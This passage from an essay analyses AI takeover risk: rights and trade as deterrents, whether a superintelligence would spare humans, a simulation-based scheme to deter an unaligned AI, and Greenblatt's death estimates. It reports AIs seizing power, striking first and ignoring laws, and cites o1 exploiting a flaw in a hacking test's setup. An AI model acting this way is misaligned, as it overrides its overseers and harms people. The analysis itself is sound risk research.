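At 1,667 trades, each side would need to be almost certain that the other would choose peace. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because both sides prefer peace but need assurance that the other will choose it too. Salib and Goldstein recommend providing that assurance by giving AIs rights before they become dangerous. Granting rights to a weak AI that people could have exploited would be more convincing than a promise, because people would be giving something up.

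Mossakowski and Grass describe a more drastic proposal by Totschnig, who also models the situation as an assurance game. He argues that people should surrender first if the probability that the AI wants to cooperate is above a fairly moderate level. Surrender would remove the AI's fear of attack, but people would then depend on its goodwill as gorillas depend on ours. Mossakowski and Grass object that the model gives each side only one move and leaves out other ways to build trust. They would prefer to give AI systems more say over their own goals and updates as they develop and prove cooperative.

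Contracts would be of little use to an AI without other rights. If its owner could confiscate whatever it earned, it would have no reason to trade, so it would need the right to own property. If people could damage it at will, their offers would amount to threats, so it would also need the right to sue for harm under tort law. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which jailed rich merchants accused of secretly practising Judaism and took their assets. Foreign traders could not recover what these merchants owed them and became reluctant to do business in Portugal.

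Companies already have these rights, although they are not human and often have goals that conflict with other people's. There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between human groups. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in earlier centuries have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But trade does not always prevent war. Britain and Germany were important trading partners in 1914. All these groups also needed goods and partners in ways that an AI may not.

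### How powerful an AI the proposal covers

Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AIs of "moderate power", whose abilities are roughly human, within a wide margin either way. People cannot reliably control such an AI, but it cannot be sure of defeating them easily. They exclude weaker AIs, which people can always switch off, and stronger ones, which could reliably overpower humanity. If the first AIs that people consider for rights are already that strong, they write, humanity will die with or without the proposal.

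They argue that an AI would have to be very powerful to leave the middle group. Its weapons would have to be cheap, leave everything it wanted intact, and work before people could respond, including by destroying their own property. Even then, it might still gain from human work, provided it was short of chips but not energy. They suggest that a powerful AI could end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors.

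This is possible, but nothing ensures that the shortages will occur in an order that favors people. An AI that needs energy to build its reactors might take it from people first. The argument is more convincing about the losses from fighting, because people can influence how large those losses are.

People may also struggle to tell when an AI reaches moderate power. The OpenAI agents that attacked another company did not threaten humanity, but their developer evidently did not fully control them. People might therefore have to decide about rights without knowing which group an AI belongs to.

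### Wealth, power and human control

An AI with a bank account could buy computing power, weapons or political influence, so legal rights might give it the means to take over. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway. In their view, at worst, granting rights would delay the conflict, although they admit that people might have won an early war but would lose a later one.

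Whether granting AI systems rights makes people safer therefore depends largely on how likely war would be without those rights. Suppose people would have an even chance of winning an early war. With rights, there is an 80 per cent chance of lasting peace and a 20 per cent chance that the AI grows too strong and people lose. If war without rights is certain, rights raise people's chance of survival from 50 to 80 per cent. But if the chance of war without rights is only 30 per cent, people would survive 85 per cent of the time without granting any, and rights would make them slightly less safe.

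Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI with property has something to lose, so a court can fine it or bar it from certain kinds of business. They suggest forbidding AIs to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. Regulators could require them to report how they use their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much an offence helped the AI gain power, because such an offence might do no visible harm until it was too late. They also oppose rights to privacy, self-improvement and unlimited copying. They take no firm position on votes for AIs, whereas *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* includes participation in democracy among its remedies.

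People could also deter an AI from attacking by making sure it would stand to lose a lot. A switch that shut down every copy of the AI could be a deterrent even if it didn't work every time. So could a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over, because people could manage without such chips more easily than an AI could. But an AI that saw people building these defences might attack before the defences were ready, for the same reason that a declining state attacks a rising one.

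These duties would not stop AIs from lawfully acquiring most of the world's wealth, which could happen if they earned higher returns than people. The ban on buying political power would then be harder to enforce against AIs.

A grant of rights could also be hard to reverse. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would quickly unite to withdraw the rights after a frightening incident, and that doing so would be less serious than withdrawing a person's rights. But if people can easily take the rights away, an AI has less reason to rely on them, which weakens Salib and Goldstein's argument that the rights would help keep the peace.

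### If trade comes to an end

Trade can keep the peace only while both sides have something to offer. An AI might buy land or machines it can use better than their owners can, but these purchases would end once it had everything it wanted. After that, people would need to sell their work, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if human work becomes worthless to AIs. They think it could take a long time for that to happen. People might learn skills that complement what AIs do, perhaps with the help of technology that AIs invent, and the law could forbid AIs to improve at certain tasks people still do better.

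If humans and AI systems expect trade between them to end, that can be dangerous long before it does. Suppose both sides know that only 1,000 trades remain, worth a total of 3,000 to each side, and the AI could gain 5,000 by attacking. The AI then does better by attacking. People who expect that attack would do better to strike first, which gives the AI a reason to strike even earlier. By this reasoning, the peace could collapse as soon as both sides know when trade will end. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation in their model requires a game with no fixed end. Uncertainty about when human work will lose its value could therefore help to keep the peace.

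Laws that protect human jobs have a similar problem. They keep people useful by preventing AIs from learning the skills to replace them, and the AIs lose more by complying as those skills become more valuable. An AI strong enough to ignore the law would eventually gain by doing so.

### Who would enforce the contracts

The reliability of a contract depends on the court that enforces it. Some political scientists argue that international law has little effect on powerful states because no world government can enforce it, and the same could be true of law between people and AIs. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI companies, judges and police officers are subject to working governments. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract, or a company to open a bank account for an obsolete model, unless the law provides for it. Even if the law could not change what either side gains from war, each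 side could learn from it what the other intends to do.

This answers the objection for small disputes, but not when a whole society wants to break its word. A Supreme Court ruling did not save the Cherokee's land. An AI would have similar reasons to doubt human courts, especially if it could not vote or help choose the judges. People, in turn, would worry that courts could not hold an AI to its side of a bargain if it could hide its money or copy itself beyond their reach.

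A court that enforces every agreement can also hurt the side that bargains badly. Most American states let children cancel their contracts because they might agree to foolish ones. Salib and Goldstein point out that today's AIs sometimes make foolish agreements too. In one case, a customer persuaded a company's chatbot to give an 80 per cent discount on an order worth £8,000. Salib and Goldstein would therefore wait to grant AIs rights until the AIs can use them to their own benefit.

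Later, people may be the ones who need protection. An AI far better at negotiating could leave them only slightly better off after each trade, or persuade them to sign away their land on terms they did not understand, as American negotiators sometimes did with Native nations. People could give themselves a right to cancel such contracts, but an AI that expected them to use that right would offer them less.

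## Whether an AI that needs nothing from humans would spare them

If an AI needed nothing that people make, trade would give it no reason to keep them alive. If people also had no means of resisting, the AI would not have to consider the losses of a war, so bargains that might hold while it still faced some risk would no longer be available. People's survival would then depend on whether the AI's other plans harmed them and whether it had its own reason to prevent that harm.

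### How species treat weaker species

Some optimists point out that powerful species rarely set out to destroy weaker ones. Sometimes both sides benefit. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, probably because the wolves find more rodents there. Other species avoid each other, as divers and jellyfish do. Most often the stronger species ignores the weaker one, as people ignore plankton. Because greater ability makes both killing and these alternatives easier, the optimists conclude that AI is no more likely to be catastrophic for people than one species usually is for another.

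But a count of species pairs is a poor guide to what an AI would do, because the two million or so named species form about two trillion pairs, nearly all of which never meet. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects several sets of past cases that forecasters could use instead, while accepting that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. A closer comparison would be animals whose land a more capable species has reshaped for its own purposes.

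In 2023, researchers at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel estimated that all wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes, compared with about 390 million for people and 630 million for livestock and other domesticated mammals. Domesticated mammals are plentiful because people want their meat, milk or company, but their owners decide where they live and when they die. People with nothing to offer an AI could not count on being kept even under those conditions.

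Gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans probably number fewer than a million altogether, compared with more than 8 billion people. Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015 to logging, farming and hunting. Mountain gorillas have done better, recovering from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than 1,000. Rangers guard them, vets treat them and tourists pay to see them. A little concern can save a small population if people direct it at that population.

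Indifference becomes more dangerous as the stronger side uses more land. Ecologists often estimate the number of species S that an area A can support as

S = cAᶻ

where c depends on the region and z is often about 0.25. Destroying half of a habitat then eventually eliminates about 16 per cent of its species, destroying 90 per cent eliminates 44 per cent, and destroying 99 per cent eliminates 68 per cent. The formula is rough, and the losses can take a long time. But the builder may be equally indifferent in all three cases, so greater capability can make extinction more likely without any change in motive.

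An AI's industry could also make the Earth too hot. People now use about 18 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. This is roughly a ten-thousandth of the solar power that reaches the planet. If energy use rose a hundredfold and the extra power came from nuclear reactors, the waste heat would warm the Earth by about 0.7 °C. A ten-thousandfold rise would warm it by more than 50 °C. An industry that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in a little over thirteen years.

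### The cost of leaving Earth its sunlight

Moving this industry into space would avoid the heat but could leave the Earth dark. The usual proposal is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of collectors orbiting the Sun. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out how machines could take Mercury apart to build such a swarm in about 31 years. Each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next, so most of the building would happen near the end. Earth would keep nearly all its sunlight for about 27 years and lose most of it in the last two or three. The surface would then freeze within months, and the oceans over centuries.

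The AI could keep the Earth lit by leaving a gap in the swarm that followed the planet around its orbit. The share of the Sun's light that Earth intercepts is

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d²

where r is Earth's radius, 6,400 kilometres, and d is its distance from the Sun, 150 million kilometres. This gives about 4.5 parts in ten billion. A simple gap would let out more light than that, because it would have to be wide enough for Earth to see the whole face of the Sun. At Mercury's distance it would be about 860,000 kilometres across and release about 14 millionths of the light. Collectors farther out could catch most of what missed the Earth. The AI would also have to maintain the gap, since broken collectors could drift into it.

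Yudkowsky rejects the argument that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compares giving up the 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light that reach Earth to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, giving you $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that is no reason to expect the money. Even if he gave away his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and he could spend $77 on far more things than that.

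In 2019 Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to repair Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. He chose that cause himself, so the gift is consistent with Yudkowsky's analogy. Yudkowsky argues only that a powerful agent will not give up even a small amount of resources for a goal it does not share. He says that preserving humanity requires an AI that cares about it, and that such an AI would not need a large solar system to do so. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts for everyone, which is about five millionths of the sunlight falling on Earth. The analogy leaves open whether an AI would care, which most of his critics dispute.

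It also assumes that the AI wants all the light it can get. Yudkowsky expects this because companies train AI systems to persist with difficult problems. In a 2024 hacking test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's setup and used it to start the program with a command that printed the answer. A company would regard a less persistent model as a failure and replace it.

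Persistence at a task is different from an unlimited appetite for energy. A chess program can defend every pawn without seeking ever more energy. Yudkowsky's stronger argument is that an AI with a hundred different goals would want all the Sun's light if even one of those goals always benefited from a little more energy.

### Would an AI care slightly about people?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI could take the energy in living things as well as the energy in sunlight. It would also have a reason to get rid of people who had just built one superintelligence and might build a rival. A commenter replies that assigning several superintelligent guards to every person would take little more energy than keeping that person alive. But an entirely indifferent AI would gain nothing from using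 even that much energy.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that an AI with even very slight concern for humans would spare them. He guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion by something like a month. Because galaxies move out of reach as the universe expands, the AI would lose some resources during that delay, but only between a billionth and a trillionth of what it could otherwise obtain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on protecting nature, respecting gods most people do not believe in and many other causes.

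Christiano still thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. He considers the following causes more likely than complete indifference:

- AIs at war with one another might seize resources or expand quickly to avoid losing, whatever this did to people.
- A weaker AI might kill people to win control, or carry out threats to make them give in.
- An AI might have some particular use for the Earth, be too impatient to wait, or dislike people.

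Soares and Christiano have also argued about where concern for the weak comes from. Christiano points out that humans, the only highly intelligent beings we know, would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. Humans evolved this kindness without anyone intending it. Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for treating people well, so he sees no reason to be confident that AI will be a million times less kind.

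Christiano says Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to particular circumstances, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and stay on good terms with their neighbours. *Niceness is unnatural* argues that a very different mind would probably fill in the details of kindness differently, and we might not recognise the result as kindness. Christiano replies that if many separate circumstances made humans kind, other minds are likely to have had some circumstances that favoured kindness too. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that kindness is extraordinarily rare, but humans are a single example and cannot show how common kindness is.

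Soares and Christiano also disagree about what an AI that cared slightly about humans would do. Soares thinks an AI may well care a little about something resembling humans, but expects it to build an improved version and discard the originals. An AI could also ruin people by granting their wishes, as you might ruin a teenager by making every whim permanent. Christiano answers that most people who wanted to help another species would stop if it objected, and could always leave it alone. The exchange persuaded Soares to take more seriously the possibility that an AI would keep people alive and reshape them.

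Even if an AI does care about people, it may not spend anything on them. Suppose that it has resources R and spends x of them on people. It might judge the result by

U = a ln x + (1 − a) ln(R − x)

where a measures its concern for people. The best choice is x = aR, so if a is one billionth, the AI spends a billionth of its resources on people however rich it becomes. Another AI might judge the result by

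U = bx + (R − x)

where b is the value of a unit spent on people, compared with a unit spent on anything else. If b is 0.99, this AI values people almost as much as its other projects but spends nothing on them, because every unit does slightly more for its goals elsewhere.

A commenter on Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) makes the same objection, arguing that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents doesn't fill 1 per cent of the pantry with apples. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes for this AI safety organisation, replies that he means a willingness to make small sacrifices, not just a slight preference. He thinks few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, even if they generally wanted to do as much good as possible. This is true of people because they are reluctant to harm those who already exist, but an AI might care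 only about how matter ends up arranged.

### Curiosity, outside buyers and tests

An indifferent AI might still keep people to study them, or in case they proved useful later. This would probably do more to protect the human species than to protect individuals. Fifty people chosen at random from around the world would carry about 99 per cent of humanity's average genetic variety, and brain scans could preserve much of what an AI wanted to know. A curious AI might also prefer experimenting on people to leaving them alone.

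Other powerful beings might care about humans and offer the AI something in return for sparing them. For example, the AI could meet aliens who wanted living humans. Some writers extend this to acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something for the other because they predict that the other will do the same. A distant civilisation might advance the AI's goals because it expects the AI to spare people.

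The prospect of selling humans to aliens would protect them only if the buyers wanted humans in particular, and wanted them alive and free. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, who might put the copies in a zoo. Stored copies would also suit more buyers than a living civilisation would. Skill at predicting others doesn't make an agent generous, either. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, written under the name So8res, Soares calls it a common confusion to think that agents who reason by predicting others are friendly to one another.

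The most detailed of these proposals comes from Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. It relies on an AI being unable to tell whether it is in the real world:

1. Suppose some human civilisation builds a superintelligence that does what people want. It later runs many simulations of worlds where people are about to build such a machine.
2. In some of these simulations, a misaligned AI seizes power, and the simulators watch what it does.
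3. If it spares people and alters itself so that it always will, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a computer to run on.
4. A misaligned AI that takes over the real world cannot rule out that it is in one of these tests, so it may spare people to be safe.

Let p be the probability the AI gives to being in a test. If sparing people costs it one planet in the real world and earns it ten in a test, it does better to spare them when

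10p > 1 − p

or when p is above 1/11, about 9 per cent. However, if sparing people also delayed its expansion and lost it a billionth of everything it could reach, the cost would be far more than one planet. The reward would have to grow to match.

Soares doubts that enough civilisations survive to bargain on behalf of the others. If humanity's success would have required 75 lucky events in a row, each with even odds, only about one in 40 billion trillion versions of our world would succeed, too few to secure much for the rest. Matolcsi finds such long odds hard to believe, and argues that the calculation should in any case start earlier in history, before so much had gone wrong.

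Other critics point out that nobody alive today can bind the future people who would have to hand over the planets. Having survived, those people might prefer to keep them. A victorious AI could also run its own simulations in which sparing people earned nothing, which would lower p for any AI unsure whether it was in a simulation. A commenter on Matolcsi's proposal replies that a young misaligned AI would not know whether the survivors would honor the deal, so it would put the chance at about even and still accept. That seems possible for a cautious AI that is unsure of its surroundings. But the AI would have to commit itself before it learned enough to settle the matter, and the proposal doesn't protect people from an AI that investigates first.

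### Estimates of deaths in a takeover

Greenblatt combines many of these possibilities into a forecast. He assumes that AIs acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power, rather than acquiring it through deals they then honour. He guesses that about half of all living people would die, and that humans would have about a 25 per cent chance of going extinct within 300 years. He also counts people as dead if they are changed against their will so much that they would consider it as bad as dying.

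Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85 per cent, either because they care or because someone else rewards them for it. He gives about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive is not enough, for example because the AIs are racing each other or never get round to acting on it. Allowing for stronger motives, which he considers 30 per cent likely, lowers this to 15 per cent. The chance of a sufficient motive is then 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 per cent. That leaves about a 28 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, which he lowers to 25 per cent to allow for AIs that do not want to expand quickly.

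| Cause of death | Greenblatt's estimate of deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill or transform people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die anyway. That adds 0.75 × 35, or about 26 percentage points, which brings the expected deaths to about half of humanity.

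The result depends heavily on the estimate of 85 per cent for the chance that the AI would care at least slightly about people. One reader of the notes put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If it is 12.5 per cent and everything else stays the same, the chance that people survive industrial expansion falls from 72 per cent to about 11 per cent. No experiment has yet shown what a superintelligence would care about once it had power, so there is little evidence for either estimate of caring.

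Greenblatt later became less optimistic. In the discussion of his notes, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35 per cent, and of the chance of something like extinction to about 25 per cent. He saw only about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would themselves care enough about people to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on them. He thought trade with outside buyers was more likely to provide the incentive, and put the chance of that at 75 per cent, provided the AIs cared about such trade and nobody paid more for a different outcome.

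Slight concern for humans is less likely to stop an AI from killing them during a takeover than after it, because an AI that might still lose has more than a billionth of its future at stake. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AIs are relatively weak and cannot be sure of winning without killing people. He also notes that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a while. Critics reply that coup leaders usually want people to govern, whereas this AI would not need them.

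### Survival without control

Greenblatt, Christiano and Soares disagree about how many people would die in an AI takeover, but all three think it would be a disaster even if nobody died. Greenblatt expects the survivors to have no power and the long-term future to be much worse. Christiano says he cares a great deal about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation, as well as whether people live. Soares thinks the difference between extinction and life in an alien zoo matters much less than losing the chance to shape the rest of the universe.

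A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* objects that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argues that someone who expects people to survive under an AI's rule should not warn them that they will almost certainly die. Soares replies that he does expect them to die, in the ordinary sense of the word.

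The ways of keeping people alive that use the fewest resources might be unpleasant. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, and running copies of people's minds on computers perhaps a trillionth. Keeping people alive in a shelter while the oceans boiled would fall in between. An AI that cared only slightly about people might choose the shelter or the computers.

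Matolcsi asks for more than this. He wants people to stay on Earth, raise children and run their own affairs for at least a billion years. But the AI would prevent them from building another superintelligence and step in whenever it judged that they were about to destroy themselves.
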